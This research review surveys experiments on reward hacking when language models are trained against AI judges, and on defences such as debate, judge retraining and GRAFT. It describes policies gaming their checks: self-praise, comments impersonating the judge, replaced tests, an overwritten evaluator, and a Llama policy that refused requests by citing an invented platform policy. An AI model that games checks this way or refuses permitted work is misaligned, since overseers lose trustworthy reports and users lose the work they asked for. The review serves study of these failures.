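In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of its criteria that the judge marked as met. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

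Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on 92.1% of both. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to count as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Subject | GPT-4o-mini, start and end of training | gpt-oss-120b, throughout training |
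|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

By the end, most of the progress the weak judge credited was not real. But these figures are not false positive rates, and they can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. For example, if a judge wrongly credits 40 new criteria in every period while correct new credits drop from 60 to 20, the wrong share rises from 40% to 67%.

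The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, when it scored 0.293 on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. Its score then declined slowly, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316. Wrong credits under GPT-4o-mini rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the one with 7 billion, so larger policies did not exploit the judge more.

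The decline may have been slow because even answers that wrongly earned credit had to say something relevant to the question. The judges' mistakes were to give credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for a point the answer implied but never stated, or for a passage on the right topic that lacked the required claim. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other.

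*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Hao and colleagues, shows how much the speed and size of the loss depend on what a judge wrongly favours. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. In each of eight runs, they added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a particular feature. These are the six runs in which the policy exploited the bonus:

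| Training questions | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
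| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. The test scores come from IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for health. For comparison, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench before training, and 33.3 and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

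Features that often appeared in good answers spread early, probably because training was already making good answers more common. Self-praise, which was more common in worse answers, took the longest to spread and did the most harm on both sets of questions. In the health runs, the policies that learned to use certain words or phrases of blessing lost most of the benefit of training but still ended slightly better than they began.

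A feature that is hard to produce also spreads slowly. Once exploitation had begun, most features became much more common within 100 steps, but the fixed format did not. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to use that format, it did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

### Runs with little or no harm

Training against xVerify-3B or gpt-oss-120b did little or no measurable harm. The same was true of two judges from earlier sections, the larger code judge of Plesner and colleagues and the judge that Arunkumar and colleagues compared with an exact reward. *RLSR* (2025) reports that policies quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, but that GPT-4o was resistant to these tactics.

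*VeriCUA* (2026) trained agents to operate software through its graphical interface, using a judge that can request a check before giving its verdict. The researchers compared every verdict with the result of an executable test. In the first half of the agent's training, a judge trained for this task agreed with the tests 4.2 percentage points more often than a judge that only had instructions. In the second half, the difference was 3.2 points. Most of the benefit of training the judge therefore lasted as the agent changed, but this comparison doesn't show whether either judge became less accurate.

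The best-controlled experiment to find little harm used a test suite rather than an AI judge. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, training against ordinary code tests instead of stricter ones inflated the reward but barely lowered performance on new problems. The experiment used five pairs of models, with the main analysis fixed in advance, and ruled out a drop of more than 0.75 percentage points with 95% confidence.

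The policy had an incentive to write wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the ordinary tests, every program that passed them failed the stricter ones, so all the positive advantage went to those programs. But the policy did not settle on any particular mistake. For the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

Each set of tests covered only one task, so a mistake that passed one set didn't help the policy with the next task. An AI judge uses the same parameters to read every answer, so it is more likely to have a weakness the policy can exploit on every task. The result is good evidence that a policy doesn't always exploit false positives, but weak evidence that AI judges are safe.

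### When the gold standard is fooled too

Most of these experiments use another AI model to measure true quality. If the policy learns to fool that model as well, a collapse in quality can look like an improvement.

This happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning judges from the previous section. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score straight away, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

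With the judges that scored straight away, the gold score rose and then fell, as it had for Gao and colleagues. Larger judges delayed the decline and produced a higher peak, which supports the view that accuracy falls gradually and predictably. But neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented a severe decline by the end of training.

With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the answers of a Llama policy trained this way, they found it had stopped doing what users requested. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits, it refused and claimed that platform policy forbade such essays. It then wrote a line that appeared to end the response, a note praising the refusal, and the text of an invented policy. It used the same strategy in all of the 100 or so examples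 they inspected.

The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of a reference model, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Adding rules against the strategy to the gold judge's instructions did not solve the problem.

When policies exploited reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score fell instead. A likely explanation is that imitation gives the smaller judge the gold judge's blind spots, so the policy learns to fool both at once.

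Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics against their own verdicts, without showing the judge the correct answers. The share of answers judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. These figures imply that the judge was already poor before training, when it accepted at least 65% of wrong answers, and that it accepted at least 92% afterwards.

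A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors, even though all the judges had to agree. If a researcher had used this panel as the gold standard and it had accepted every correct answer, the measured accuracy would have been about 61% (the 20% that were correct plus 55% of the 74% that passed but were wrong). Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so much that the nine judges are worth only about two independent votes.

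Even an accurate panel can miss a decline in quality that its rubrics don't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the original model to the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The steady improvement under the stronger judge was therefore real only if the rubrics captured what people want from an answer.

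A flawed gold standard can also overstate a verifier's errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the ordinary tests but failed the stricter ones, and confirmed that 1,342 of them (48%) were wrong. Many of the others failed because the stricter tests were faulty or used invalid inputs. Counting every disagreement as an error would have roughly doubled the false-positive count.

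### What accuracy before training predicted

The clearest link between ordinary accuracy and training results comes from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,000 human-labeled answers, half of them correct. The judge sees a reference answer for each question. Gupta and Joshi report that training against judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse, while training against judges with 92% or more improved it.

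Random errors can't easily explain the harm. Because half of the answers are correct, a judge with 81% accuracy has a J of 2 × 0.81 − 1 = 0.62. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, training with that J should be slower but still improve the policy. The judge's errors were probably systematic, or its J on the policy's own answers was much lower.

These percentages are not general thresholds. GPT-4o-mini scored 92.85% on this benchmark but was the weak judge in the rubric experiment, where it had no reference answer and had to check many separate criteria. xVerify-3B scored 90.35%, below the 92% mark, but training with it and a rule-based checker together still produced a good policy.

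Accuracy also dropped when Yan and colleagues selected harder cases. They built a second benchmark from answers on which five strong judges had split three to two, and had people label the answers. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's fell from 95.8% to 71.8%, even though nobody had trained a policy to produce these answers.

Among similarly accurate judges, accuracy was no guide to the outcome. Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement:

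| Judge | Agreement before training | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, scores straight away, uses rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, scores straight away | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasons in its own way | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to the end |

The policy trained against the judge with the lowest agreement got the highest gold scores, because it learned to produce outputs that the gold judge overrated. The kind of error a judge made mattered more here than a four-point difference in agreement.

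### Short runs and single runs

The experiments differ in how long they ran and how they measured true quality:

| Study | Judge | Policy | Measure of true quality | Length in steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Zeng and colleagues | Fine-tuned, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o with known answers | Over 450 | Collapse |
| Huang, Zeng and colleagues | xVerify-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o with known answers | 550 | Steady improvement |
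| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Panel of three models; HealthBench | At least 450 | Slow decline after step 200 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-7B | Panel of three models; HealthBench | At least 450 | Improvement by the rubrics, decline without them |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, scores straight away | Three models, 4–8 billion | gpt-oss-120b | Up to 1,200 | Rise, then severe decline |
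| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, imitates gold reasoning | Three models, 4–8 billion | gpt-oss-120b; reading the outputs | Up to 1,200 | Gold score rose; Llama policy learned to refuse |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B with a bonus | Qwen3-4B | The same judge without the bonus; benchmarks | Over 470 | Exploitation in six of eight runs |
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Test suite | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Stricter tests | 400 | Almost no loss |

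Several of these failures would not have appeared in a shorter run. Neither case of self-praise, the most harmful bias, would have shown up in a 400-step run. If Liu and colleagues had stopped at step 600, they would have seen only slow improvement with the reasoning judges. This is less of a concern for the test suite result, because rewarded errors did not increase when the run continued to 800 steps.

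The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much a policy has searched. Huang, Zeng and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers per step, or about 3.7 million by step 450. Lyu and colleagues sampled 256 per step, or 76,800 in their full 300-step run. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being an exploitable answer, the larger run has a 97% chance of sampling one by step 450, and the smaller run has a 7% chance by step 300.

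Long runs can overstate the problem for a developer who stops training at the right time. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, stopping at step 200 would have kept the full gain. But the judge's score was still rising at that point, so the developer would have needed another signal to know when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that requires no other judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the policy is to produce the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it.

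In all four main runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. This suggests that developers may be able to use it to detect a gradual decline in time. It has not been shown to work for a sudden collapse or for a decline that the rubrics don't capture.

Many of the comparisons also use only one run per setting, including those of Mahmoud and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. The experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed shows why a single run can mislead. If two judges each have a 50% chance of causing a collapse, training once against each will make one look safe and the other dangerous half of the time. Even three runs without a collapse would be weak evidence of safety, since either judge would produce that result one time in eight.

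## Whether a judge can keep pace with the model it scores

Most of the judges discussed so far stayed fixed while the policy changed. A developer can instead retrain the judge during optimization, or give it help that improves along with the policy. If this keeps the judge's error rates on the newest outputs close to those on ordinary outputs, the accuracy measured before optimization is informative again.

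### Retraining on fresh outputs

Developers who train on human feedback can periodically collect ratings of the current policy's outputs and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate what this is worth. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model and a distance of d/k. If the constants a and b are the same in every round, then

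gain per round = (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k))

Since log(d/k) equals log d − log k, the k rounds together give

total gain = d × (a − b × log d) + b × d × log k

The first term is the gain from covering the same distance with one reward model, so retraining adds b × d × log k. For a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and d = 10, the formula gives:

| Rounds k | Distance per round | Total gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
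| 1 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.00 |

The added term contains b but not a, so retraining reduces the loss that Gao and colleagues link to unfamiliar outputs. It doesn't reduce the loss they link to noise, because each new reward model has its own noise for the policy to select. If the proxy score in this example rises by 0.7 per unit of distance, ten rounds raise it by 7 and true quality by 5. The gap of 2 is regressional Goodhart and stays the same for any number of rounds.

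The formula cannot hold for every k, because it predicts unlimited gain from dividing a fixed distance into ever smaller rounds. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance per round. It also assumes that distances add up across rounds. The paper tests neither point and leaves experiments with several rounds to future work, so the formula remains a prediction.

The time between rounds also matters. In the earlier example of a policy that learns to write a lone brace, 300 outputs labeled at step 48 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one lone brace. If the developer waited another 48 steps, half the outputs would be lone braces.

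In Gupta and Joshi's arithmetic experiments with injected errors, some runs alternated between the flawed verifier and a perfect one. With the perfect verifier every ten steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued still improved, but later. Preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the policies kept producing the trigger.

Updating a judge may achieve little without new information about which answers are correct. For example, some methods reward a policy for its own confidence. In a comparison Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy exploited a frozen confidence scorer at around step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy went 150 steps without being exploited. In longer runs elsewhere, training with this kind of reward still collapsed. In another experiment, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers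 targeted particular problems rather than choosing them at random.

### Training a judge on its own failures

A failure that is still rare will seldom appear in a random sample of outputs, so a developer may do better to search for failures and train the judge on those. Gupta and Joshi's AdvJudge-Zero searches the text a judge is itself likely to produce for short strings that change its verdict from reject to accept. These strings raised the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic strings produced rates of 27.5–58% on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

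In this work, fine-tuning the judge on such strings prevented all eight collapses. Over ten GRPO runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42 and the median from 168 to 40. The average fell much further than the median, so most of the improvement came from a few runs that had produced very many false positives.

New searches still fooled the fine-tuned judges, probably because fine-tuning covers only the failures that the previous search found, and the next search looks for outputs that the new judge still accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 kinds of worthless output, and each round of searching and fine-tuning removes 30% of those that remain. After five rounds 168 are left, and after ten, 28.

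Whether a judge's remaining failures matter depends on the policy. If each search finds the failures that a policy would also find first, the policy may produce the others too rarely for training to reinforce them. That would explain how the fine-tuned judges could prevent every collapse even though a new search still found failures. The protection would then be temporary, since a longer run or a stronger policy might reach the remaining failures.

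Training examples also matter. Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on correct verdicts rather than on its failures. This made it more accurate on ordinary answers, but their policy still exploited it. Gupta and Joshi report that training another judge on truncated answers, all labeled wrong, cut its acceptance of empty reasoning phrases and similar tricks to 0.1%. But the researchers tested that judge only on fixed outputs, not during reinforcement learning.

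### Debate

Retraining requires correct labels. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to work without them. Two AI debaters argue before a weaker judge in a zero-sum game. If one misleads the judge, the other has a reason to expose the error, and this opponent becomes more capable as the policy does.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reading comprehension. Two language models that could read a passage argued for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who could not read it chose between them. Compared with judging without any arguments, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for language-model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Optimizing the debaters to be persuasive, partly by sampling several arguments and keeping the most convincing,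 made judges more accurate, even though the arguments were not selected for truth. A likely reason is that a passage contains better evidence for the right answer, so the debater defending that answer gains more from arguing well.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several less favourable results. Early experiments with human debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, and later ones succeeded with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Results were also more mixed when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Gould and colleagues (2026) used best-of-n as a substitute for training and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little.

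Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested debate under full reinforcement learning. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were correct. The judge stayed fixed throughout training and had no access to reference answers. In the debate runs, the model being trained also acted as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts that accepted the solution, r, and the critic's was 1 − r.

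The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance; the medical judge's is 0.90 on ordinary answers. Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily during training. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through the run, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

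With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an exact answer check provided the reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap to the exact check. After the peak, accuracy held steady with the critic and declined without it. This stability matters more than the two extra points at the peak, because a developer with no correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

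Weaker optimization could explain part of this stability, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only about half of each batch trained the solver. However, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and matches between earlier and later versions suggest that neither player was improving much by then. The policy had apparently stopped learning to fool the judge, rather than continuing to learn slowly.

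In preliminary experiments, critics that did not train gave results similar to or worse than using no critic. This is direct evidence that the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

A critic can also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think models trained by debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

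When the judge was weakened by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again and brought accuracy almost to the level of the stronger judge with only a critic. But the replies relied on capital letters and accusations, so the better verdicts did not come from politer arguments or, as far as was visible, from more honest ones.

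A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a worse outcome. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They suspect the problems were too easy for the model, which led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning. Both experiments used mathematics, where a critic can usually point to a mistake. On questions of taste or values, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

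### Helpful and misleading provers

Debate leaves the judge fixed, but Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained the judge along with the models it scored in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems. Training alternated between a small verifier, which served as the judge, and two kinds of larger model, called provers. Both kinds earned rewards for solutions the verifier accepted, but a helpful prover's solutions had to be correct and a "sneaky" prover's had to be wrong. The verifier then trained on solutions from both, with known answers as labels.

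Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People given little time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so the training that improved the verifier also produced a model better at misleading people. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites the work as an example of policies learning to cheat too subtly for a judge to notice.

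The method requires correct labels during training, which the medical company would have to buy from doctors. It could still be useful if a verifier trained on problems with known answers remained hard to fool on problems whose answers are unknown.

### Confining what a model learns from cheating

Ward and colleagues take away the policy's incentive to fool the judge. Developers often add a monitor, a verifier that flags cheating, and reduce the reward for flagged outputs. Training then optimizes against the monitor as well. Their method, GRAFT, keeps the monitor's verdict out of the reward and uses it to decide which parameters learn from an output. It adapts an idea from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), a method for confining what a network learns to chosen parts of it. Training works as follows:

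1. The developer adds two sets of new parameters to a model and freezes the original ones. One set will stay and the other is removable.
2. The model writes answers with both sets switched on and receives the usual flawed reward.
3. If the monitor flags an answer, only the removable set learns from it, with an update twice the normal size. Otherwise both sets learn.
4. The model also practises a similar task that offers no way to cheat, using only the permanent set.
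5. After training, the developer deletes the removable set.

GRAFT also leaves flagged answers out of the group mean when it calculates advantages, so that cheating answers don't raise the mean and shrink an honest answer's advantage. Suppose that in a group of eight, four cheating answers and one honest answer receive a reward of 1, and three failed answers receive 0. The ordinary mean is 0.625, which gives the honest answer an advantage of 0.77. The mean of the four unflagged answers is 0.25, which raises the honest answer's advantage to 1.55.

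The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a puzzle that asks for a Python expression combining given numbers into a target. The model also returned the test that checked its solution, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule against reusing numbers, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every replaced test but none of the other cheats.

With a penalty for flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers, while the monitor's measured rate of cheating was zero. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers during training, and deleting the removable parameters cut cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Deleting one set of parameters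 without first routing the updates left cheating at about 22%, so the drop to nearly zero depended on the routing.

Cheats the monitor could not detect never became common under GRAFT. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already earning full reward from a detectable cheat gains nothing by discovering another. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the method also worked on a fixed set of transcripts, where the model does not explore. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on programming transcripts, half of which contained cheating, and labeled only a fifth of the cheating ones. When a prompt then told the model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts. The result comes from a single training run, and by the 3/N rule the true rate could still be about 3%.

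In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note that their experiments cover only small models and simple monitors. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors were fixed rules rather than AI judges. The researchers also chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so the results do not show how often penalties fail in practice.

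GRAFT often teaches the intended task less well than a penalty does, possibly because some useful skills end up in the removable parameters. If the model comes to write only cheats, there are no honest answers left to reinforce. In six toy environments, the model practiced the same task with only its permanent parameters, with a penalty for flagged answers. Without that practice, performance on the intended task fell to almost zero in two of the six. Deleting the removable parameters also leaves undetected cheating in place if what they learn from detected cheats does not carry over to undetected ones.

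### Exact checkers and misstated theorems

An exact checker does not need to keep pace with the model it scores. Barring bugs in the checker, a proof that Lean accepts is valid no matter how capable the model that wrote it. The remaining risk is that the formal statement may not match what its author meant.

Such mistakes are common in published tests. Gupta and Joshi cite *Faults in our formal benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman that reports 4,833 findings, 398 of them proved mechanically. Some faults inflate scores. For example, a theorem about every natural number below zero is vacuous because no such number exists, so a model can prove it without doing any of the intended mathematics. Other faults make a statement impossible to prove. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so the statement that (a −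 b) + b = a for all natural numbers is false, although it is true for integers.

A policy that exploits one misstated theorem gains nothing on other theorems. The danger is greater when a model translates ordinary questions into Lean during training, because a recurring translation mistake could affect many questions. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates the policy's most common answer into a formal statement and rewards the answer only if a proof succeeds. The system's precision was 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong even though Lean had checked every proof. Training with this system still matched training on the true answers. One model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks with the system and 35.56 with the true answers. The policy apparently could not exploit the translation mistakes, at least in those runs.

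An exact checker also has to be protected from tampering by the policy. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It learned to do so in 99.9% of its attempts, and its true success rate ended at 1.2%. In a separate test of AI agents, securing the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing the agents' success on the tasks.
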